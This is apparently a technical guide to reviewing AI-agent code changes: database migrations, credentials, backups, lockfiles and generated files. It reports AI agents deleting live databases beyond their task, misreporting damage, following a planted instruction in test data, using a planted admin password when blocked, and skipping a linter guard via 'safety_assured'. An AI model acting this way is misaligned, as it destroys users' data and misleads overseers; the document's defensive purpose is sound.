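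Framework code that looks harmless can produce destructive SQL. In Rails, `create_table :users, force: true` first drops any existing `users` table and all its data. The SQL that a framework prints for a migration can also be incomplete. If a Django migration runs a Python function that edits rows, `sqlmigrate` prints only a comment in its place, so the reviewer has to read the function itself.

For each statement, the reviewer works out which existing rows it changes, what it locks and for how long, and whether the version of the program now in use will still work afterwards. In the invoice migration, adding the column passes all three checks. Dropping the other column fails the first check because it deletes the references, and it fails the last because the shop's current order page still displays them.

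### What migration linters detect and miss

A migration linter checks a script for known dangerous patterns, usually without running it. Squawk is a linter for PostgreSQL files, and the Atlas migration tool includes its own linter. Strong Migrations instead stops a Rails migration when it reaches a dangerous step.

| Tool | What it detects | What it misses | How a pull request can silence it |
|---|---|---|---|
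| Squawk | Renames, type changes, dropped tables, required columns, and indexes or constraints that block the table | Anything that depends on the live data or the size of the table | A `squawk-ignore` comment or a changed `.squawk.toml` |
| Atlas | Changes that fail on existing data, scans that block the table, dropped tables and columns | Whether the new values are correct | Changed settings in `atlas.hcl` |
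| Strong Migrations | Dropped and renamed columns, type changes, and steps that block the table | Dangerous backfills, the contents of raw SQL and, by default, down scripts | A `safety_assured` block or a disabled check |

For the agent's currency migration, Atlas would give two warnings about the `SET NOT NULL` line. One (MF104) says that the change might fail if some values are missing, and the other (PG303) that it needs a full scan of the table. Atlas can also add a check that runs on the live database just before the migration and stops the deployment if an order has no currency. That feature is part of its paid version, but a project can run the same query itself:

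```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE currency IS NULL;
```

Squawk has a rule against adding a required column to an existing table, according to a 2024 copy of its rule list in Postgres Weekly. This rule would catch the agent's first attempt. Squawk reads only the text of the script, so the user has to supply any missing information through options. `--pg-version` specifies the version of the live database, and `--assume-in-transaction` is for migration tools that wrap each file in a transaction.

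Strong Migrations would stop at the same `SET NOT NULL` step if the agent had written it with Rails' own commands. It would also stop if the agent had put the SQL into an `execute` call, but only because it can't inspect raw SQL. To continue, the agent has to wrap the call in a `safety_assured` block. The tool's error message for a dropped column includes this block, along with an instruction to deploy a change to the application first. An agent can copy the block and skip the deployment, and the migration will run.

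The reviewer should search the diff for `safety_assured` and `squawk-ignore` and ask why each one was added. A `squawk-ignore-file` comment with no rule name turns off every rule for the whole file.

It is hard to tell whether a type change is destructive by matching patterns in the script. Kaya and colleagues wrote a list of forbidden patterns that blocked their other destructive schema changes but let through a type change that narrowed a column. Changing a column to `integer` may widen its range or round its values, depending on the old type, which the script doesn't show. A linter can flag every type change, but then a person has to sort out the harmless ones.

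Linters are also poor at catching wrong values. If the agent's `CASE` expression gave British orders the currency EUR, the SQL would still be valid, the column would have no missing values, and every stage would succeed. Before relying on a linter, a team can run it on a file of the statements in the table of harmful changes. Reviewers then have to add any statement that passes without a warning to their own list.

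### Rehearsing on a copy

A rehearsal shows how long the migration takes and what it does to real data. The developer restores a recent copy of the live database to a separate server running the same database version, then runs the migration there. The copy contains customers' names and addresses, so it needs the same protection as the original unless the personal data is replaced. Invented rows can be used to measure timing, but they won't include the errors found in real data, such as a misspelled country in an old order.

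For the currency column, the developer times the first hundred batches and multiplies by 50. If they take 100 seconds instead of 50, the full backfill will take about 83 minutes. Disk usage also matters, because PostgreSQL writes a new copy of each row it updates. Updating all 50 million orders at once could nearly double the size of the table, while working in batches gives the database a chance to reuse space during the backfill.

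After the backfill, a query by country and currency shows whether the values are plausible:

```sql
SELECT country, currency, count(*)
FROM orders GROUP BY country, currency ORDER BY country;
```

The developer compares a sample of the results with the payment provider's records, which don't depend on the agent's rule. In two more quick tests, the developer stops the backfill halfway and restarts it, then runs the current version of the shop on the new structure to see whether it can still take an order.

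Rehearsing a migration on a copy of the database can't show how long it will wait for a lock, because no customers are using the copy. An `ALTER TABLE` that took a millisecond on the copy may have to wait for a bookkeeper's report to finish on the live system, and every new order will then wait behind the `ALTER TABLE`. The script the reviewer approves has to include the lock timeout, because whoever runs the migration may not think to set it.

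## Running a migration: credentials, environments and recovery

A migration that passes every check can still destroy data if someone runs it against the wrong database. The extent of the loss and the chance of recovery depend on the backups and on the permissions of the account that runs the migration. An agent with live credentials can also ignore the script and run its own commands, which no reviewer sees in advance. Agents did this in four cases between July 2025 and July 2026.

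### Four agents that deleted live data

Kaya and colleagues summarise the first three cases from posts by the people involved. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the fourth from a developer's Reddit post.

| | SaaStr, July 2025 | DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 | Personal website, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Building an app with Replit's agent, during a code freeze | Moving infrastructure | Work on the staging environment | Reworking comparison pages |
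| Access | The agent's access through Replit's platform | Cloud rights that included deleting the database | A token from an unrelated file | A direct connection to the live Supabase database |
| Command | Not named | `terraform destroy` | `volumeDelete`, sent to Railway | `prisma migrate diff` |
| Loss | The live database | The live database and its automated snapshots | The live database and the backups stored with it | The contents of all 22 tables |
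| What restored the data | The platform's rollback | A snapshot that AWS support held internally, a day later | The hosting company's own backups | Backups and other copies, only in part |

At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the agents deleted the infrastructure that held the database. Database permissions can't prevent this, because the command goes to the cloud provider, not the database. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the resources it manages, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything on the list. The agent at DataTalks.Club ran it with an out-of-date state file and deleted the live database along with other resources.

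PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, hosted its database with Railway. PocketOS's agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, found a credential mismatch in the staging environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. According to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), a retelling of founder Jer Crane's post, the agent used a token that someone had created to manage the company's web domains but that could also delete volumes. A copy of the post on Readwise shows the command, a single web request containing the token and the volume's ID. Railway didn't ask for confirmation. It also stored each volume's backups in the volume itself, so the newest backup Crane could still use was three months old.

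Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that Crane started rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Jacobs treats the most recent months of data as permanently lost, but Railway later recovered everything.

In the July 2026 case, the agent used `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, Prisma can empty a shadow database and rebuild it from the scripts in the migrations folder, although the command's name suggests that it changes nothing. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database. The folder was out of date, so two tables that its scripts didn't mention, BlogPost and ApiKey, disappeared completely. The other losses included users, reviews and nearly 130 records of software tools. A reviewer could have read every script in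 that folder without seeing the danger, because it came from the address on the command line.

None of the four accounts describes someone running an approved migration script, so more careful script review would probably not have prevented any of these losses. Teams need separate controls over what an agent can access.

### Founders' accounts and agents' explanations

Part of the published PocketOS story comes from the agent. Crane asked it to explain what it had done and posted its reply, in which it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Jacobs misattributes some of this text to Crane. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about details that the agent reported.

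Railway has confirmed the request and the immediate deletion, but there is no comparable confirmation of the agent's reasons. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards from the record of the conversation, so it can be plausible without giving the actual cause.

Agents can also be wrong about the damage. At SaaStr, the agent told the founder that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. In the July 2026 case, by contrast, the agent stopped and correctly reported within minutes that it had destroyed the database.

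Kaya and colleagues found that agents left no usable account of the damage they had caused in test databases in 149 of 739 damaging runs (20.2%). In 123 of those runs the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it had reached its limit of 15 turns. In at least 26 of the 616 runs with a written report, the agent missed or denied the change. Whoever responds to an incident should therefore compare the database with a backup to find out what changed, and ask the provider what it can restore.

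### What Railway changed

Railway's dashboard already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the API, which the agent used, deleted data immediately. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explains that automated deployment scripts relied on the API carrying out any authenticated request. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to API deletions too. A daily.dev summary of the post adds that Railway also delays the deletion of backups, is working on narrower tokens, and lets agents connect with short-lived tokens instead of long-lived ones stored on disk.

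The delay would have saved PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. It wouldn't help if a rarely used database were deleted on a Friday evening and nobody noticed until Monday. The delay also applies only to Railway's own resources, so an agent connected directly to a database can still drop a table immediately.

### Scripted mistakes and minimum backups

Kaya and colleagues studied what happens when a harmful command reaches the database, and how much the outcome depends on the database and its settings compared with the model.

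The first part of their study used no model. The researchers scripted 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table, updating every row or running a staging cleanup on live data, and ran them on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. One of the 22 didn't apply to any of the four databases, and a few others didn't apply to SQLite. The researchers had marked every 50th live row as protected and checked whether those rows survived.

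Permanent loss occurred in 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and database without a backup, and in none with the minimum backup that each database's documentation describes. Recovery is usually harder than it was in this test, because the researchers took each backup just after loading the test data and nothing legitimate changed before the mistake. A real shop would need to preserve orders placed since the backup. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restore, so accounts need a separate check.

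The researchers also used the scripts to compare two ways of preventing damage: a restricted account that could read and change rows but couldn't alter the database's structure, and a filter that blocked commands matching a list of dangerous patterns. The restricted account stopped every dropped table and schema change, as its design guaranteed, but it didn't stop any of the updates that overwrote a whole table. The filter stopped all those updates, but the researchers had written the filter and the test mistakes in the same week, so it may be less effective against mistakes they didn't anticipate.

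Neither one stopped the staging cleanup from running on live data. The cleanup consisted of ordinary deletions that the account was allowed to make, and nothing in the commands showed that they were running on the wrong database. The reliable way to prevent this mistake is to give the agent an account that doesn't work on the live database.

### Small models on nine databases

In the second part, six small open-weight models worked on nine databases and similar data systems in 9,468 runs. Typical requests were to free disk space or clean up staging, and the prompts didn't mention the hazards. The table covers the four main models on the 12 core tasks. Each figure is based on 432 runs, except the two ClickHouse figures for the default account, which are based on 431. The default account was an administrator in most of the systems. The "Original records" figures exclude runs that lost only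 a backup copy of the orders table.

| System | Any permanent loss, default account | Any permanent loss, restricted account | Loss of original records, default account | Loss of original records, restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
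| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | No user accounts | 6.2% | No user accounts |

Cassandra did best because it takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. The agents destroyed protected rows on Cassandra about as often as on PostgreSQL, but the rows could be restored from the snapshots. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default. The researchers tested recovery on both systems seconds after each mistake, so the ClickHouse figure measures recovery when someone notices at once.

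More than half of the losses with the default account (215 of 392) affected only the backup copy. In 154 of those runs, the task told the agent to remove everything except a list of tables, and the list left out the backup. In the other 61, the agent deleted the backup to free disk space. The shop would still have had its orders but would have lost the copy it relied on to recover from a later mistake.

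Two setup choices also raised the figures. MySQL normally keeps a log of changes that can help rebuild lost data, but the researchers cleared it before each run. On Valkey, they put the live data in the database that every connection opens by default. In 23 of the 57 Valkey losses, the agent tried to empty staging without first switching to it, and emptied the live database instead.

**Least privilege**

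The restricted account eliminated the loss of original records on Valkey and Kafka, because it couldn't run the commands that had caused most of those losses. On PostgreSQL it made no difference, with 21 such losses under each account. The restricted PostgreSQL account could still delete rows, as many applications need to, and most of the losses came from those deletions.

The test data included a support note with an instruction for "automated assistants" to delete all cancelled orders. Agents following it caused 11 of PostgreSQL's 21 losses. On ClickHouse, MySQL, PostgreSQL and SQLite, agents that read the note followed it 35% to 48% of the time. Agents also sometimes deleted a table's rows when the restricted account couldn't empty the table with one command. This happened in 6 of 36 disk-space runs on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

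**The live schema change**

Some agents that weren't allowed to add the required currency column added it using an administrator's password that the researchers had planted in the data. This happened in 18 of the 33 runs in which they saw the password. Across all the other tasks, agents saw it in 73 runs and used it in 6. The models seem to have been much more willing to use it when the change they had to make was blocked, and an agent with a migration to finish is in the same situation. None of the 18 runs ended in permanent loss.

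**Limits of the study**

The study tested only small models and no commercial agents. With the default account, the rate of permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across models and varied about as much across databases. The table's percentages therefore can't predict how often Claude or Codex would cause a loss. The mechanisms, such as Cassandra's snapshots, don't depend on the model.

Four of the researchers' seven hypotheses failed. They expected the scripted mistakes to have different outcomes on different databases, but only one mistake did. They also expected agents to use the planted password in a task designed for it, but the agents never found it there. The rate of missing or misleading reports fell just short of the predicted level, and the data didn't show that agents follow hidden instructions equally often on every database. The hypotheses about backups and least privilege passed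 largely because of how the tests worked. The third that passed, that attempted damage varies more between databases than between models, held only under the original measure.

The researchers made several of the most useful counts after seeing the first results, including counts of how often original records were lost and how often the password was used outside its intended task. No person independently checked the automatic scoring. The researchers also make a database tool, LibreDB Studio, and sell a related product.

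In their test of a change freeze, no agent changed anything in any of the 612 runs. This result is reassuring but narrow, because the prompt announced the freeze and asked only for the number of cancelled orders. SaaStr's founder had also declared a freeze, but his agent deleted the database during a much longer project.

### Separate accounts for each environment

For the shop's invoice migration, the first step is to decide which accounts exist and who holds them.

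| Account | Where it works | Rights | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `agent_dev` | A disposable copy | Everything | The agent |
| `shop_app` | The live database | Read rows and make the changes the shop needs | The running shop |
| `shop_migrate` | The live database | Change the structure | The deployment job, after approval |
| Backup writer | Separate backup storage | Add backups, but not delete or overwrite them | The backup service |

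PostgreSQL lets only a table's owner or a superuser alter or drop it. If `shop_migrate` owns the tables, the shop can run without that power:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders OWNER TO shop_migrate;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE ON orders TO shop_app;
```

The second line leaves out `DELETE` because the shop cancels orders by changing their status. For deletions, this closes the gap that remained in the experiment, but a bad `UPDATE` can still overwrite every order. Changing the owner also makes row-level security apply to the shop's own account, which would bypass it as the owner.

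The password for `shop_migrate` should be available only to a deployment job that runs from the main branch. On GitHub, the project can store it in a protected environment restricted to that branch. If the password is an ordinary repository secret, an agent that can push a branch can also push a workflow that reads it. In the many projects that run new migrations automatically after a merge, whoever approves the merge also approves the change to the live database.

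The developer should then look for credentials that the agent could find by accident, as the PocketOS agent did. This command lists the files in a projects folder that contain a PostgreSQL address:

```
grep -rlE 'postgres(ql)?://' ~/projects
```

A search of the repository won't find cloud credentials, which often sit in the home directory, or tokens for services such as Railway. Running the agent in a container that has no access to the folders that hold them is safer than trying to find every key. If the agent needs a cloud role, that role shouldn't include permission to delete databases or their snapshots.

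The deployment job should also check where it is before it changes anything:

```sql
SELECT current_user, current_database(), inet_server_addr();
```

The job compares the result with the expected values and stops if they differ. The database name alone doesn't identify the project, because the main database in every Supabase project is named `postgres`.

Under these restrictions, the agent can't look at the data itself when something breaks on the live site, so a developer has to run the query and pass on the result. A separate test database and one backup elsewhere would have prevented most of the trouble in the July 2026 case, though such precautions may seem excessive for a personal website.

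### A disposable copy for the agent

An agent needs a realistic database to try a migration on, because an empty one hides most problems. Making a full copy of a large database for every attempt used to be too slow. Some databases can now create a copy that shares the original's stored data, and they write new data only when one of the two changes. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports cloning a 100 GB table this way in 0.2 seconds, while writing a full copy took 115 seconds and another 34 GB of storage. Several of the researchers work for MatrixOrigin, which makes the database, and they ran the test on their own server. The paper also notes that Neon can branch a whole PostgreSQL database in a similar way and that Supabase offers writable copies.

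The system can also list the rows that differ between two copies. After 1,000 rows were changed in the same large table, the comparison took 0.19 seconds, while an equivalent SQL query took 316 seconds. A reviewer can use the list to check whether a backfill changed any orders it should have left alone.

A copy protects the original database only if the agent can't reach the original. In Git4Data, a clone can be another table in the same database, so an agent with rights to both could still drop the wrong one. The copy for the shop's agent should have its own address and password, and the live database should reject that password. Any shadow database that a tool such as Prisma needs should be kept with the copy. If the copy contains real customer data, the agent may send some of it to the model's provider, so the developer should replace customers' names and addresses before the agent gets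 access.

When the agent has finished, the developer deletes the copy and keeps only the migration script. The deployment job then runs that script on the live database, which the agent has never accessed.

### Backups and a timed restore

At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the command that deleted the database also deleted its nearest backups. A backup should therefore be in a different account, where neither the agent nor the deployment job can delete it. A replica, a second server that continuously copies the first, isn't a backup, because a column dropped from the first server disappears from the replica within seconds.

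The shop also needs a log of changes since the last backup. Suppose it makes a backup at 02:00, and at 14:00 the migration drops the `reference` column from the invoices. The bookkeeper notices at 14:25. The backup alone doesn't contain the references of invoices created since 02:00, but with the log as well, the developer can restore the database as it was at 13:59.

Replacing the live database with that version would discard every order placed after 13:59. The developer instead restores it to a second server, copies the old invoice table into the live database as `restored_invoices`, and puts back only the missing column:

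```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ADD COLUMN reference text;
UPDATE invoices SET reference = old.reference
FROM restored_invoices AS old
WHERE old.id = invoices.id;
```

Developers should practise restoring the database before an emergency. In a restore test, the developer rebuilds the database on an empty server and times how long it takes before a test copy of the shop can open an invoice. The developer also compares row counts, looks for the newest order and lists the database accounts. The test should use only credentials that would still be available if the live server were lost. Otherwise, it could succeed even if, for example, the only key to the encrypted backups is on that server.

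If downloading the backup takes 40 minutes, replaying the log takes 25 and the checks take 15, the shop would be closed for 80 minutes after losing its database. An owner who can accept only an hour could back up the database every six hours, which shortens the replay, or keep the latest backup closer to the spare server. The team should repeat the test as the database grows and before any migration that deletes data.

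## Generated files: regenerating and comparing

The lockfile and the nine files in `src/generated/` account for 1,190 of the 1,900 changed lines in the invoice pull request. The reviewer regenerates these files instead of reading them.

### Why these files escape review

GitHub collapses a file in the diff if it appears from its name and contents to be generated by a tool. It also collapses very large files. Reviewers can click to open a collapsed file, but they have little reason to if they assume a tool wrote it.

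*The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 developers about lockfiles. All five who used the JavaScript package managers npm or pnpm found lockfiles too long and hard to read. Most of the developers who committed lockfiles looked at package names, addresses, versions and the number of indirect dependencies, but none looked at the hashes. The Rust and Go developers had no complaints about readability, so the problem is partly the format.

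The assumption that a tool wrote the file can also be wrong. One interviewee had pasted an old entry into a lockfile by hand to undo an update that broke the project. An agent may likewise edit a generated file directly when an error message points to a line in it. It may also change the source without regenerating the file, or run a different version of the generator and rewrite thousands of lines at once. Even when none of this is malicious, a reviewer can easily miss a malicious line among so many changes.

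A pull request can also make GitHub collapse hand-written code. The `.gitattributes` file tells Git and GitHub how to treat particular files, and two lines in it are enough:

```
src/routes/**      linguist-generated=true
db/migrations/**   -diff
```

The `linguist-generated` setting makes GitHub collapse changes to the routes. With `-diff`, Git treats the migrations as binary files and reports only that they differ. The reviewer can look for changes to these settings with `git diff main...invoice-pdf -- '*.gitattributes'` and then read the affected files with `git diff --text`, which overrides `-diff`. `git diff --numstat` also prints hyphens instead of line counts for files that Git treats as binary.

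### Regenerating and comparing

The reviewer first finds the source and the generator. A comment at the top of the file often names them, and the commands in package.json usually show how to run the generator. In the shop, `npm run generate` reads a description of the server's API and writes the API client, the code that the web pages use to call the server. If nobody can name a file's source, the reviewer has to read it as if it were hand-written.

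Next, the reviewer checks whether the pull request changes the generator's version or settings, because the comparison is only useful with the right ones. The reviewer then runs the generator in a fresh container without credentials, since the pull request may have altered code that the generator runs:

```
git switch --detach invoice-pdf
npm ci --ignore-scripts
rm -rf src/generated
npm run generate
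git status --porcelain --ignored -- src/generated
```

The last command should print nothing. It is better than `git diff` here because it also lists files that exist in only one of the two versions. The reviewer should check the lockfile before running any of these commands, because `npm ci` installs whatever the lockfile lists, including the generator.

Suppose eight of the shop's nine files match and the ninth differs in one line. The committed file contains `credentials: 'include'`, while the generator writes `credentials: 'same-origin'`. The agent's version sends the customer's login cookie even when the request goes to another website. The agent probably made the change because the pages and the server had different addresses on the developer's machine. The developer should change the test setup or the generator's settings, then regenerate the file. Even a good edit doesn't belong in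 a generated file, because the next run will erase it. If the edit fixed a security flaw, the flaw will return.

Some differences are harmless, since generators may write the current date, the name of a local folder or a list in random order. Many build tools accept a fixed date through `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which removes one common cause. The reviewer can read the remaining differences if there are only a few lines, but if there are hundreds, it is quicker to reject the file and ask the author to regenerate it with the project's version of the tool.

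A match proves that the output follows from the source, given this generator and these settings, but not that the source or the generator is safe. A backdoor in the source, or anything a compromised generator adds, will appear in both copies. The comparison reduces how much the reviewer has to read, but the source still needs the same inspection as any other code.

### A lockfile entry that points outside the registry

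Suppose the PDF package needs a small package called glyph-table. Its entry in the shop's lockfile looks ordinary:

```json
"node_modules/glyph-table": {
  "version": "2.0.4",
  "resolved": "https://registry.npmjs.example/glyph-table-2.0.4.tgz",
  "integrity": "sha512-Q7kd..."
}
```

An attacker can put a modified copy of a package on a server other than the real registry, `registry.npmjs.org`, and write that copy's address and hash into the lockfile. In npm 11, `npm ci` downloads the file from that address by default and installs it because its hash matches the one in the lockfile. The hash protects against later changes to the file, but not against this attack, because the attacker calculated it from the modified copy.

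| Check | Finds the entry? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `npm ci` and the project's tests | No | The file matches its hash, and the copy still works |
| `npm audit` | No | The name and version are those of the real release |
| Running `npm install` with the altered lockfile in place | No | npm keeps existing entries that satisfy the manifest |
| Searching for addresses outside the registry | Yes | The server's name is different |
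| Looking up the package's hash in the registry | Yes | The registry lists a different hash |
| Repeating the installation from the old lockfile | Yes | npm writes the registry's own address and hash |

The search for outside addresses takes one line, and it should print nothing in the shop's project:

```
jq -r '.packages[].resolved // empty' package-lock.json |
  grep -v '^https://registry\.npmjs\.org/'
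```

The slash after `.org` prevents an address such as `registry.npmjs.org.example` from passing. Projects that use a company registry, or that keep several packages in one repository, also need to allow their own addresses. An attacker can get past this search by publishing a malicious package in the real registry and pointing the lockfile entry at it. lockfile-lint can check both the server and the package name in each address.

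Repeating the installation catches both versions of the attack. The reviewer starts from the commit where the branch split from `main`, so that npm never sees the agent's lockfile:

```
git switch --detach $(git merge-base main invoice-pdf)
npm install NAME@5.1.0 --package-lock-only --ignore-scripts
git diff invoice-pdf -- package-lock.json
```

If an indirect dependency has had a new release since the agent installed the packages, npm may choose the newer version. The `--before` option limits npm to releases that existed on a given date, so the reviewer can set it to the date of the agent's commit.

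Two of the 15 developers Gamage and colleagues interviewed, both working in Rust, already verified contributions in roughly this way. One repeats the contributor's change to the manifest and checks that the lockfile changes "in the exact same way". The other copies the contributor's version of the project and runs `cargo update`, in case the contributor included something malicious. That command also updates other packages to newer versions, so the lockfiles may differ even if the contributor did nothing malicious. Most of the interviewees were leading contributors to active open-source projects who had accepted one of 59 invitations, so we can't tell from the study how common the practice is.

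An install command that enforces the lockfile catches mismatches between the lockfile and the manifest. When the two disagree, `npm install` silently updates the lockfile, while `npm ci` stops with an error. Cargo needs `--locked` to do the same and pnpm needs `--frozen-lockfile`, but Poetry, Gradle and Go enforce the lockfile by default. GitLab's feature request *Verify if lock file matches dependencies declared* describes such a mismatch as a potential route for abuse, but the glyph-table entry doesn't cause one, because its name and version are the ones the manifest resolves to.

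### An automated lockfile check

Maven, a widely used build tool for Java, has no built-in lockfile. *Maven-Lockfile* (Schmid, Lundell and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that adds one and checks it on every pull request. If the pull request changes the manifest or the lockfile, the tool generates a new lockfile and commits it there. Otherwise, it compares the packages with the existing lockfile and fails the build if they don't match.

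A job that replaces the submitted lockfile and commits the new one removes most hand edits, but it also lets the build pass. The reviewer has to look at the job's commit to see that the submitted lockfile was different, and the job needs write access to add that commit. For security, a job that only compares the files and fails on a difference is simpler, and it can run with read access.

To test the comparison, Schmid and colleagues unpacked and repackaged gson, a Java library, which changed only the timestamps inside the archive. Maven-Lockfile reported that the hash had changed, while the project's own tests passed with the altered library. This result shows that a different hash isn't proof of an attack. The experiment covered only one harmless change in one project, the tool's own, so it is weak evidence of how well the check works elsewhere.

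The tool can download its hashes from the package repository or calculate them from the copy on the developer's machine. A hash calculated from the local copy can't reveal tampering that happened before the download.

Maven-Lockfile, the researchers' own project, also shows why the generator's version has to stay fixed. When the researchers checked its old releases, two from version 3 needed version 2 of the tool, because version 3 had added fields to the lockfile format and the project's lockfile still came from version 2.

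### Bundles and source maps

A bundle combines many source files into one that a browser can load quickly. Minification removes whitespace and shortens names, which can leave a single line of several hundred thousand characters. An edit to that line could add code that copies card numbers to another server, and the diff would be nearly impossible to read. GitHub actions written in JavaScript also often include a committed bundle. GitHub runs the bundle, so a reviewer who reads only the action's source hasn't read the code that runs.

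The same gap exists between packages and their repositories. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, examined the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries. In 20.1% of the updates they analysed, the package contained at least one file missing from its repository. Some of these files were generated, and others were included by accident. Imtiaz and Williams excluded all these files from their measure of code review, because nobody can trace such a file to a reviewed change without a record of how it was built.

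The attackers behind the xz Utils backdoor, which a developer discovered in March 2024, put the script that activated the malicious code in the release archives but not in the repository. Rebuilding the archives from the repository and comparing them with the published ones would have revealed the extra file.

Build output can also match its source and still expose too much. A source map links each part of a minified bundle to the original code so that developers can understand error messages. It often contains that code in full, including the comments. An agent may turn on source maps while investigating an error and leave them on. The reviewer's build will then produce the same maps, so the comparison will show no difference.

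The reviewer therefore needs a list of what the project will make public. For a package, `npm pack --dry-run` prints the files that npm would upload. For a website, `find dist -name '*.map'` lists the source maps in the output folder. If the shop needs the maps for error reports, it can upload them to its error-reporting service and keep them off the public site. The build can also copy settings into the bundle, so the reviewer should search the output folder for the project's known passwords and keys.

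### Test snapshots

A snapshot is a stored copy of a program's output during a test, such as a web page or a reply from the server. Later test runs compare the new output with the stored copy and fail if they differ. With the test tool Jest, adding `-u` to the command replaces the old snapshot with the new output, and the test passes.

Suppose the agent changes the order page to load the customer's full record. The snapshot test fails, the agent runs it again with `-u`, and the pull request contains this change:

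```diff
   "number": "1001",
   "total": "119.00",
+  "internalNote": "Late payer, check before shipping",
```

The shop now sends customers the notes that its staff write about them, and the snapshot test will fail if someone fixes the leak. Regenerating the snapshot can't reveal the problem, because the new code produces the same output.

The reviewer should therefore read every changed line of a snapshot, even though the rule is to leave the rest of the test folder to automated checks. If a snapshot is too long to read, the author can replace it with a short test that lists the fields a customer may receive.

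### Workflow files written by a compiler

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs an agent automatically, for example when someone opens an issue. The developer writes a Markdown file with settings such as permissions and triggers at the top and instructions for the agent below. The command `gh aw compile` turns the settings into a normal workflow file whose name ends in `.lock.yml`, which GitHub then runs.

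GitHub's *Compilation Process* describes how the compiler checks the settings, creates and orders the jobs, replaces the tags of outside actions with commit hashes, and writes the compiled file. That file doesn't include the instructions. According to GitHub's *Editing Workflows*, GitHub loads them from the Markdown file each time the workflow runs, so new instructions take effect without recompiling.

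| What the pull request changes | Effect after the merge | Result of recompiling |
|---|---|---|
| Only the instructions | The agent follows the new instructions on its next run | The files match |
| Only the settings in the Markdown file | The old settings remain until someone compiles | The files differ |
| Only the `.lock.yml` file, by hand | The workflow runs with the edited settings | The files differ |
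| The settings, followed by a compile | The new settings apply | The files match |

The reviewer still has to judge the change in both cases where the files match. Such changes are common. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,575 changes to these Markdown files and found that 37.8% affected only the instructions.

Each compiled file also contains a hash of the settings in its Markdown source. When the workflow runs, it recalculates the hash from the Markdown file and reports any difference. GitHub's *Frontmatter Hash Specification* (2026) describes this as a way to find files that someone forgot to recompile, not as protection against tampering. Anyone with write access can change the settings, compile them and commit both files. The hash covers only the source, so it should also still match if someone widens the permissions in the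 `.lock.yml` file by hand, but recompiling would reveal that edit.

The comparison can miss a malicious change to `actions-lock.json`, the file where the compiler stores the commit hashes of outside actions. The compiler checks this file before it queries GitHub, so if a pull request adds the hash of a malicious commit, the reviewer's compiler will use it too and the two workflow files will match. The reviewer should therefore restore the file from the main branch or delete it before compiling. Deleting it makes the compiler look up every hash again, and some may differ only because a tag has moved.

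GitHub's *Workflow Structure* shows that each compiled file starts with a "DO NOT EDIT" notice and a list of the secrets and outside actions it uses. The reviewer can use the list to see quickly what the workflow can reach, but only after confirming that the file matches a regenerated copy, because a hand edit can change the workflow without changing the list. According to the unofficial guide *cli tooling*, the tool's setup command marks all `.lock.yml` files as generated, so GitHub may collapse them. The reviewer should open them anyway.

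Other tools edit these files too. *GitHub agentic workflows and Renovate* describes a pull request in which Renovate, an update service, changed a commit hash directly in a compiled workflow. GitHub advises against merging similar pull requests from Dependabot because the hashes should come from the compiler.

The source may also be in another repository. Khelifi and colleagues found that 108 of 365 projects (29.6%) had at least one workflow compiled from somebody else's Markdown file. If the owner has edited that file since, recompiling may bring in new settings that nobody in the project has read. If the compiled file names the exact commit of its source, the reviewer should compile from that commit before considering an update. Some projects also alter the files after compiling. GitHub's *recompile-workflows*, a set of instructions for one such project, requires running a second script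 after every compile, so the reviewer should compare the files only after both steps.

### Invisible characters

Some characters are invisible. A few of these change the direction of the text, which is necessary for mixing Arabic or Hebrew with English but can also make a line of code look like part of a comment. Others take up no space, so a string that looks empty can contain thousands of them, and a short function can decode them into a program and run it. They can also hide instructions to an agent in a Markdown file.

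In most generated files, the byte-for-byte comparison finds any character that the generator didn't write. Hand-written files and snapshots need a search, shown here for Linux:

```
git diff --text main...invoice-pdf | grep -anP \
  '[\x{200B}-\x{200F}\x{202A}-\x{202E}\x{2060}-\x{2069}\x{FE00}-\x{FE0F}\x{E0000}-\x{E01EF}]'
```

The search will also find some emoji and legitimate characters in translations. In the shop, a hit in the Arabic translation is probably harmless, but one in a route or a workflow needs an explanation. GitHub warns about some of these characters when it displays a file, but reviewers will only see the warning if they open the file.

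### Committing generated files or building them in CI

A project can avoid some of this work by not committing generated files. The automation service then creates them from the source at each build, so the pull request contains no long generated diff in which to hide an edit.

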